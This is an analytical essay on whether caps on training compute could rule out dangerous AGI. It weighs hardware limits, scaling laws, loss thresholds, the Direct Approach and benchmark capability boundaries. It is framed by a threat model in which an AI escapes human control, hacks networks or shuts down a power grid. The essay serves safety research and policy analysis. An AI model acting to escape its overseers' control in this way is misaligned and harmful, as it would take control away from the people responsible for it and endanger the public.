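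Cogliati's later writing states the limits more confidently. *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans or ?* (2025) says that 64 KiB of total storage is "definitely sufficient" to prevent an AGI from gaining independence, and that 2 MiB is very likely sufficient. *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* describes the minimum hardware that can support an AGI, whatever the technology, as a physical constant, but accepts that it may be impossible to determine. It also argues that an AGI that takes care not to harm others probably needs more hardware than one that doesn't. A limit between the two amounts would then permit only the harmful kind.

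### A language model on a Commodore 64

Hackaday's *LLM Ported To The C64, Kinda* reports that a programmer called ytm has put a language model on a Commodore 64. The model has 260,000 parameters and continues children's stories. Ytm compares it to a three-year-old who has heard the beginning of a story and carries on as well as a small vocabulary allows. Most of its sentences are grammatical, but the plot soon becomes incoherent. In one sample, a girl sees a big red ball that is too high to reach, and a few lines later tells her mother she can't find it.

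The model doesn't refute Cogliati's claim, because ytm had to add 2 MB of memory, 32 times what the machine came with. Even if each parameter took only 2 bits, the parameters would fill 65,000 of the original 65,536 bytes and leave almost no room for the program. Fluent language on the unexpanded machine also wouldn't prove that an AGI could run there, because Cogliati treats fluency only as necessary for manipulating people, and a program can write good sentences without being able to do much else.

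The model undermines his way of counting, because it has no list of 20,000 words and builds its text from 512 tokens, with 64 numbers for each. It also casts doubt on his suggestion that someone could prove 512 KiB too little for fluent language. He cites SHRDLU, an early program that needed roughly that much memory, had a vocabulary of fewer than 500 words and handled only conversations about toy blocks. At one byte per parameter, the story model would take up half of 512 KiB. It is a counterexample only if a muddled children's story counts as fluent, so "fluent language" needs a defined threshold, just as "general intelligence" did.

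The model's developer trained it for 100,000 steps of 65,536 tokens each, or about 10^16 FLOP by the 6ND formula. This took roughly ten minutes on an A100 chip and would take about 13,000 years on a Commodore 64, even one with enough memory.

### Low estimates for running a system

Cogliati's later post, *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, uses a different stand-in for AGI, a version of the Turing test without deception. The computer has to convince a person that it is at least as smart as a human, rather than that it is human. Cogliati says that almost any computer from the past decade with 4 GiB of memory can run a language model that passes, and that in most conversations the model will seem at least as smart as a fifth grader. By this standard the Raspberry Pi moves from "unknown" to "yes". But the test only measures how smart a computer seems in conversation, which requires much less than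 escaping human control, so the two posts exclude different capabilities.

Cogliati also relies on Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who set a much higher bar in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Byrnes considered a system that can do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gave a 75% chance that, a few years after people learn how to build such a system, a single gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run it at human speed.

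Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's work on the brain, counting 10^13 to 10^14 signals passing through synapses each second and allowing one operation for each. He thinks a well-designed program would need far fewer operations, perhaps a hundredth as many, because it would carry out the brain's method directly instead of imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers much faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. He therefore regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, and the card's rated speed is close to that, at 8.3 × 10^13.

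A commenter on the post's Alignment Forum copy objected that the card reaches this speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers, whereas brain activity is sparse. Byrnes worried most that researchers would miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and have to make up for it with brute force. In 2024, a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. Byrnes then raised his estimate of what an adult brain stores from about 10 gigabytes to perhaps 100, but kept his headline probabilities.

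Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an even lower estimate in a conversation that Byrnes quotes. He suggested that a superintelligent programmer could probably fit human-level intelligence on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought human programmers might manage it on a home computer from 1995, after a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes found no written argument for either claim and doubts the first. The 286 can address only 16 MB of memory, which he suspects is too little for the knowledge a person uses. He also cites the objection that processing live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame. A feed of 640 × 480 pixels at 30 frames a second has more than 9 million pixels a second, which is too much for a 286. This is a true lower bound, because it counts work that no method can avoid. But it excludes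 only systems that have to watch video at that resolution, and a system could hack computers without doing that.

All three writers estimate the hardware needed to run a finished system. Cogliati added a note saying so to his later post, and warned that training a model to pass his test would probably take a decade or so on a high-end home computer. Byrnes shows that the compute needed to run a system is a poor guide to the compute needed to train it. Raising a person to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. For language models, Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio at several hundred million. A year at 10^14 FLOP/s is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so the first ratio implies a training run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under a limit of 10^24, and the second implies one of about 10^30, which is over it.

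### A theorem about learning to behave like a human

An exact target lets us prove something about every possible algorithm. A safety argument that uses the proof must also show that a dangerous system would need to meet that target.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program, within a given size limit, that satisfies

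Pr[ the program's behaviour in situation s is in B_s ] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the score that random guessing would get. The margin ε(n) can be very small, but it must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For example, if 4 of 16 behaviours are human-like, guessing scores 25%, so with n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, the program has to reach 26%. Dr. Ingenia can sometimes fail, as long as her chance of success meets the same condition as ε(n).

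The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle gives pairs of inputs and outputs and guarantees that one of two cases holds. Either a small, efficient program predicts every output from its input, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to tell which case holds. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, meaning that no efficient method solves it. Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. One could run it on the puzzle's data several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one. If that program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second would. This would solve the puzzle efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such learning method can exist.

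Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They think this also applies to broad capacities such as language and reasoning.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof starts with a problem about human behaviour but then requires Dr. Ingenia's method to work on any data that a computer can efficiently generate. Computer scientists have long known that no method can do that. Human behaviour is a special case with a lot of structure. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

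He supports this by applying the proof to an easier task. If "behaving like a human" is replaced with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known test of image classification, every step of the proof still holds. Yet programs have learned to classify those photographs. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. First, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done. Second, an attempt to show that some part of this behaviour is unlearnable might rely on people being able to carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. He doubts that they can, and points out that learning gets easier if the data include their written working. Third, real learning methods have built-in biases that may suit the task, as those of some neural networks suit images. He claims only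 that nobody has proved human-like AI unlearnable, not that it is learnable.

His objection succeeds against the proof as it stands. Even a repaired proof would not give a compute limit, because "intractable" describes how fast the required compute grows with n, not how much is needed for any particular n. If the task took 2^n operations, 10^24 FLOP would be enough for situations of about 80 bits, or ten characters of text. If it took 2^(n/1000), the same compute would be enough for about 10,000 characters. Both grow exponentially, and the theorem doesn't establish which is closer to the truth. A system also doesn't have to behave like a human to be dangerous, since a program could shut down a power grid without choosing the moves that a person would.

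In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further and call AGI mathematically impossible on any computer. They argue that intelligence belongs to complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that no model will be able to act intelligently in open-ended surroundings. If they are right, no training run can produce AGI, whatever its size.

### Legg's bound on universal predictors

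Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a lower bound that does hold for every possible algorithm. It concerns programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A program "learns to predict" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The complexity of a predictor p, K(p), is likewise the length of the shortest program that does what p does. Legg showed that if p can learn to predict every sequence of complexity n or less, then

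K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. A predictor that can cope with every sequence up to a given complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. This holds even if it has unlimited time, memory and data.

The proof uses a program that runs any given predictor p and always outputs the opposite of p's prediction, so p is wrong at every step of the resulting sequence. The program consists of p plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence has a complexity of at most K(p) + c. If p can predict every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must be more complex than n, and so K(p) + c > n. Legg also showed that the bound is nearly tight, because some predictor of complexity only slightly above n can predict all sequences of complexity up to n.

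No program that fits into the Commodore 64's 524,288 bits of memory can learn to predict every sequence whose complexity is much greater than that. This exclusion is sound, but if a brain works like some program of finite length, people have the same kind of limit, and they are still intelligent and sometimes dangerous. A simple program can also predict many individual sequences that are far more complex than itself, such as a million random digits followed by zeros forever.

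Sequences that only complex programs can learn to predict are also extremely slow to generate. Legg proved that one short, fixed program can learn to predict every sequence whose n-th digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce, for all large enough n. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and keeps those that match the digits so far. The bound on program length therefore doesn't apply to these sequences, but predicting them this way takes a lot of compute, more than 10^24 steps by the fortieth digit. This method is crude, and a cleverer one might need far less.

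Another of Legg's theorems shows that, above a certain complexity, standard mathematics cannot prove that any particular program predicts every sequence up to that level, even if it does. He estimates this limit at roughly 1,000 bits. Proving that a program is too short to have this ability is easier, because it only requires counting the program's bits.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal definition of intelligence in 2007. In words, as Everitt and colleagues quote it, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

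Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each one counts in proportion to 2^(−K(μ)), so every extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight.

Nobody can compute this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K for all of them. Proving that a program is the shortest one that generates an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may keep running with no way to tell whether they will ever produce the right output, which is the halting problem again. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, is also incomputable, so the exclusion "no computer can match AIXI" is true for any amount of compute.

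A lower score could serve as a threshold in theory. Everitt and colleagues argue that the definition measures what matters for control, since the more intelligent of two agents with conflicting goals will typically get its way. But Υ averages performance over all computable worlds, and people need to know what an agent can do in the actual one. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^−301, and a description of a real bank's computer network would be far longer, so the ability to break into any bank might barely raise a program's Υ. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages can change K by a constant, and a change of 20 bits makes an environment's weight about a million times larger or smaller. A low score could reassure people only if someone showed that every agent able to do serious harm in the actual world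 scores higher.

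## A loss value as the threshold

A language model's loss, unlike universal intelligence, is easy to measure on any text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss at each step is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its loss on the text is the average over all tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0. An exclusion with this kind of threshold is a claim that no run of at most L FLOP will produce a model with a loss below, say, 1.8 on a stated text.

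Compute predicts loss better than it predicts any other measure of a model. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found that the avoidable part of the loss follows a power law in compute for images and video as well as text, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about the same percentage. Averaging probably explains some of this smoothness. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) breaks the average into the losses on single tokens, which, as its title indicates, models learn in steps. If the steps come at different times, the average over many tokens can still fall smoothly.

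### The scaling formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are still the numbers of parameters and training tokens, but L now stands for the loss instead of the compute limit. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because many sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the added loss from limited training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

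Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with a larger budget should increase N and D equally. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio C = 6ND becomes 120N², so a run of 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. The formula then gives

L = 1.69 + 0.076 + 0.151 ≈ 1.92

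A run of 10^26 FLOP has ten times as many of each:

L = 1.69 + 0.035 + 0.079 ≈ 1.80

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit using 240 data points recovered from the colours of a published graph, and found that the formula didn't match them. Part of the mismatch came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, as the original team confirmed. The new fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

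Both sets of constants describe much the same experiments, but they lead to very different exclusions. The figures below assume 20 tokens per parameter.

| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 10^24 FLOP | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| Loss at 10^26 FLOP | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| Compute for a loss of 1.90 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute for a loss of 1.80 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | No amount is enough |

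The last entry follows from the corrected E, which is above 1.80. The standard error of E is 0.03, so a loss of 1.80 may still be reachable. A speaker who picks a threshold this close to E can't tell whether the exclusion depends on compute.

Both columns also extrapolate a long way. Many of the runs behind the formula had fixed compute budgets, the largest of which was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A budget of 10^26 FLOP is over 30,000 times larger. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the cheaper runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and used it to predict runs with 50 times more compute. The formula predicted those runs poorly, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew, although it describes the whole dataset well when fitted to all of it.

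The curve also describes only one family of networks trained in one way, so it does not give the compute that other methods would need. Before 2022, developers followed an earlier scaling law, which favoured larger models and less text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new ratio of model size to text, with no other change, reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM.

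### What a difference of 0.11 means

Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.11 with the original constants and by 0.08 with the corrected ones. A drop of 0.11 raises the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token from 14.7% to 16.5%. These differences multiply over a long text, so the larger model would assign a given passage of 1,000 tokens a probability about 10^49 times higher. We can't infer from either comparison whether the larger model could run a company or carry out a cyberattack.

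Chinchilla can be roughly compared with Gopher, an older DeepMind model that has four times as many parameters but was trained with about the same compute. Their predicted losses differ by only 0.06 under the original formula and 0.03 under the corrected one. Yet Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects. A drop of 0.11 could therefore bring a substantial gain in ability, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities would improve. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* notes that scaling laws for loss do not directly predict performance on tasks.

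Average loss also discards information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two models can have the same average loss but very different distributions of loss across tokens, which could reflect different abilities. For example, one might be slightly better at common words and the other much better at the rare tokens that complete a proof.

### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) is the one serious attempt to connect loss with human-level work. Its method, the Direct Approach, estimates a model's k-performance, which is how much of the model's output a judge would have to read to tell reliably that a human expert didn't produce it. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program probably plays about as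 well as a grandmaster or better.

The connection with loss runs through E. If E really is the unpredictability of human text, then the remainder, L − E, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. (Statisticians call this the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) It also equals the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, one who knows both sets of probabilities, about where the text came from. The evidence from successive tokens adds up. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. Apart from a modest correction for cases in which the judge ends up wrong, this gives

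k ≈ s × ln 9 / (L − E)

where s is the "slowdown", the number of times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one.

With the original constants, L − E is 0.23 at 10^24 FLOP, so an ideal judge needs about ten tokens. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a median of 53 for s, which raises k to about 500 tokens. At 10^26 FLOP, k is about 1,000. Epoch AI believes machines that mastered scientific work would transform the economy, and puts the average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens. For k to reach that length, L − E must fall to 0.021, which takes about 10^31 FLOP with the original constants and 5 × 10^28 with the corrected ones.

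The other inputs are even less certain. Epoch AI took its median for s from an internal poll, in which the 15th percentile was about 10 and the 85th was 290. Its range for the necessary k runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu propose measuring s by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they are 90% sure who or what wrote it. They acknowledge that the formula strictly applies only to the models and data that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

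Even with perfect inputs, the Direct Approach would estimate a sufficient amount of compute, not the necessary one. It assumes that a system nobody can distinguish from an expert must be as competent as the expert. Barnett and Besiroglu stress that a competent system need not be indistinguishable from a human, since a program can play Go brilliantly and play like no human. A system might likewise do excellent science in a style that no reader would mistake for a person's, and it might need far less compute than a perfect imitator. Epoch AI therefore calls its result a "soft-upper bound" and moves its estimates towards 10^25 FLOP to compensate, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett gives 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound for transformative AI, and 10^30 to 10^35 as his central estimate with the algorithms of 2022. Someone who cites such figures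 to show that 10^24 FLOP is too little is mistaking an upper bound on the necessary compute for a lower bound.

### Human-level loss

Setting the threshold at a human's own loss may seem simpler. Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* describes the Direct Approach as building on his earlier proposal, which extrapolated language models' perplexity to roughly human-level performance. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss measured with natural logarithms. One widely cited comparison put human perplexity at 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which would have left models well behind humans.

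Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the figure of 12 to a curve that someone had extended far beyond its data, and ran two experiments. In the first, 60 people read passages from web pages and guessed each next token, seeing the right answer after every guess. They were right 29% of the time over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, scored higher than every participant. Practice helped little. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

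Loss depends on the whole set of probabilities, so counting correct guesses doesn't measure it. People can't state 50,000 probabilities for every word, so 54 participants in the second experiment saw a passage and two candidate tokens. One was the true continuation and the other came from the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Participants said how likely each was to be the true one, and the experimenters calculated an approximate human perplexity from 1,640 such answers. This perplexity was worse than that of small GPT-2 models.

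The second result is weaker than the first. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and they could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, so poor calibration probably explains part of the gap. People in both experiments also had to work with unfamiliar word fragments, and the gap in the guessing game shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues kept only whole words. They think some people might beat a small model with enough practice, but that even the best people are very unlikely to beat a much larger one.

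A model the size of GPT-Neo-125M would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens, the amount GPT-3 saw. If T is "human-level loss", an exclusion with a limit of 10^24 FLOP is therefore false, because such a model reaches T with several thousand times less compute. Reaching human-level loss did not make those small models generally capable. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherent text than GPT-2 although they predict text less well. A writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to estimate the probability of all the plausible ones, including rare names and facts that few people remember.

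### Different tokenisers and different texts

The definition of a loss threshold must also include how the developer splits text into tokens. A model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln V, where V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. That is 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 12.2 for one of 200,000, even though neither model has learned anything.

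Researchers usually get around this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) gives the standard reason, which is that every tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, starts from the same bytes, so the scores should be comparable. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this measure, bits per byte, also gives some tokenisers better scores than others. Among untrained models, those with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens score best on English web text. Two published tokenisers with 200,000 tokens each differ by 0.88 bits per byte before training. If a token averages four bytes, increasing compute from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP improves the score by only about 0.04 bits per byte. The gap is probably much smaller than 0.88 for trained models, but even a twentieth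 of that would hide a hundredfold difference in compute.

Bits per byte is also a poor guide to test scores among trained models. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenisers. If lower loss went with higher scores, the correlation between bits per byte and test scores would be strongly negative. It was −0.30 on school mathematics and +0.02 on a grammar test. They also prove that no measure can meet three desirable conditions at once: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions always get the same score, and all untrained models tie.

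Comparisons between languages are also biased, because the same content takes more bytes in some scripts than in others (*Apples to Apples?*, 2026). Loss also depends on the kind of text, since some texts are more predictable than others. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) partly corrects for this with a formula that converts a model's loss after training on one dataset into the loss it would have had on another. The conversion roughly held across six datasets of code and English, but it fails if the architecture or training algorithm changes. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the pre-training data shifts such relations substantially, while changing the tokeniser or architecture has little effect.

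A speaker can avoid most of these problems by specifying one tokeniser and one test text. The exclusion is then precise, but it no longer covers a developer who uses another tokeniser, and doing well on that text may have little to do with the harm people fear.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever produced good answers. This can greatly improve the model's mathematics or programming without changing its recorded pre-training loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) therefore models the gains with a separate S-shaped curve relating the share of problems solved to the compute used for reinforcement learning. So far such curves support only short extrapolations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that extrapolations up to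 twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but more erratic in coding and planning.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) partly restores the link between pre-training loss and problem-solving. In its experiments, models with a lower loss consistently solved more problems after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the relation grew more regular as that amount increased. A speaker could use this to state a joint exclusion, with one limit on pre-training and another on reinforcement learning. But the evidence on where performance levels off comes only from models with 20 million parameters. A joint exclusion would also still need a level of problem-solving as its T, with loss used only to predict it.

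*The Coverage Principle* (2025) suggests replacing loss with coverage, the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality answers. It argues that methods such as sampling many answers and keeping the best can succeed only if coverage is high enough. Suppose two models have the same loss, but one finds a working attack on a computer network once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a million. With a thousand attempts and a way to check them, the first will almost certainly succeed and the second will almost certainly fail. Coverage is much closer than loss to what a safety argument needs, but measuring it requires a list of tasks and a standard for good answers, which amounts to a benchmark. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts benchmark scores directly from the training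 budget, without using loss.

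## A benchmark score or combined index as the threshold

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. If T is a benchmark score, an exclusion is a claim such as that no model trained with at most 10^24 FLOP will score above 60% on a certain exam. A benchmark score is easier to interpret than a loss value, because people can look at the questions. Researchers can also check the exclusion against thousands of published scores.

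### The capability boundary

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a ceiling of this kind in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used results for about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test scores for downloadable models, and tested about 2,400 more themselves. For each benchmark, they fitted a "capability boundary", a curve that 98% of the models at any given compute should fall on or below.

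The method is quantile regression. Ordinary regression runs a curve through the middle of the data, because an error costs the same in either direction. Quantile regression makes the costs unequal. Here, a model that scores r above the curve costs 0.98 × r, and one that scores r below it costs 0.02 × r. A model above the curve is therefore 49 times as costly as one equally far below, and the cheapest curve leaves about 2% of the models above it. Zhang and colleagues gave the curve an S shape, or sigmoid:

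q(z) = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

In this formula, z is the base-10 logarithm of the pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve and H is the height of its rise. The other two constants set where the rise happens and how steep it is. Since β can't be negative, more compute never lowers the boundary. If the top of the curve, y₀ + H, is below the threshold score, the formula implies that no amount of compute is enough to reach it, as with a loss threshold below E.

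At 10^24 FLOP the fitted boundaries are as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions, such as a word limit | 83% |
| BBH | A mixture of tasks, mostly reasoning | 70% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set from school mathematics competitions | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps about short stories | 54% |
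| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU exam | 56% |

Only the compute for pre-training the base model counts towards the 10^24, but the scores come from finished models, after whatever fine-tuning and reinforcement learning their developers chose.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a boundary holds for later models. They divided the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MUSR and MMLU-Pro, the share of newer models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped, but not enormously.

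The leaderboard also provides less evidence than its number of models suggests, because most entries are fine-tuned variants of the same few base models. Llama 3 8B accounts for over 600 of them, and only about two dozen base models had ten or more variants in any one period. An exclusion concerns training runs, and hundreds of variants of one base model are weak evidence about what another run with the same compute could have produced.

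The boundary kept rising on MATH Level 5, and it rose on IFEval in the earliest comparison. The leaderboard's scoring method may partly explain why these two differ from the four stable benchmarks. On those four, it compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model can't write out its reasoning first. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the model writes a full answer. Much of the recent progress has come from training models to reason at length, and a test that doesn't let them do so won't measure that progress.

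Zhang and colleagues ran their own tests on models dating from April 2024 to March 2026, including newer families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. The leaderboard's boundaries also held for these models, except on MATH Level 5, where several models from new families scored well above the boundary. These gains were mainly at high compute.

In a separate fit by model size, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of the rise comes from training on more text, which takes more compute. But a model of this size can process almost 13 trillion tokens before it reaches 10^24 FLOP, so 54% is a doubtful ceiling for mathematics scores even below that limit.

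### Why the boundary is not a maximum

The boundary is set so that 2% of models exceed it. If the boundary is exactly right and 100 teams each train a model with the same compute, the chance that no model exceeds it is 0.98^100, or about 13%, assuming their results are independent. An exclusion has to hold for all 100 teams and for everyone who tries later.

Zhang and colleagues had good reasons not to use the highest score instead. It tends to rise as more people submit models, even if methods don't improve, and a single outlier can determine it. They give the example of Benchmaxx, a variant of Llama 3.2 1B that scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best variant of the same base model scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but they note that other teams usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated high score may come from training on the test.

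Benchmaxx is a counterexample to the exclusion "no model trained with at most 10^24 FLOP will exceed 70% on BBH", even though someone planning a training run can reasonably ignore it. A model with a billion parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. Anyone who wants to discount the result has to add a condition, such as that the developer did not train on the test questions, and someone then has to check whether it was met.

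New methods are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues say that a new training recipe or architecture could raise the boundary at the same compute, in which case they would see too many new models above the curve and fit a new one. Refitting is a sensible way to maintain a forecast, but it means that the class of algorithms, A, contains only the methods that developers have already used and published. The boundary supports the claim that someone following current practice with 10^24 FLOP is unlikely to beat 42% on GPQA, as this leaderboard marks it, but it gives no lower bound on the compute needed.

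### One number for many benchmarks

Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. If two models both score 0%, or both score 99%, the benchmark can't show which is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has an ability c_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty d_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

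score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (c_m − d_b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 3, a model half a unit more able should score 82%, and one half a unit less able should score 18%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About a fifth of the possible pairings had a score, which was enough to put everything on one scale because models scored on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the difficulties of the two. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

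The fit does not use training compute, so the link to compute is a separate finding and isn't true by construction. Ho and colleagues model it as

c = k ln C + b

where C is training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. To estimate k they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to ability. By this figure, going from GPT-4's ability to GPT-5's with unchanged methods would take about 500 times the compute. But k was 0.20 for Llama 2 and only 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The first value gives a factor of about 190 and the second about 6,300.

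That uncertainty carries over to any compute limit derived from the index. It also affects the estimate of how fast methods improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

### An exclusion in index points

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. An exclusion could read:

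> No model trained with at most 10^24 FLOP, by methods published before October 2026 and with ordinary prompting, will reach 150 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The speaker is 90% confident.

The published values allow a rough check. Llama 2 70B was trained with 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and scores about 114 points, while gpt-oss-120B was trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 141. The two anchor models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit equals about 24 points, and a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9. The sixfold difference in compute accounts for about 7 points of the 27-point gap between Llama 2 70B and gpt-oss-120B. The other 20 come mostly from two years of better methods.

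Scaling gpt-oss-120B down to 10^24 FLOP would lower its score by about 6 points, to 134. With the methods of August 2025, a model at the limit would therefore have been 16 points short of the threshold. If methods kept adding ten points a year at fixed compute, the gap would close in the first half of 2027. This estimate rests on two models and one uncertain constant, and the true date could easily be a year or more earlier or later, but the estimate can be tested and updated.

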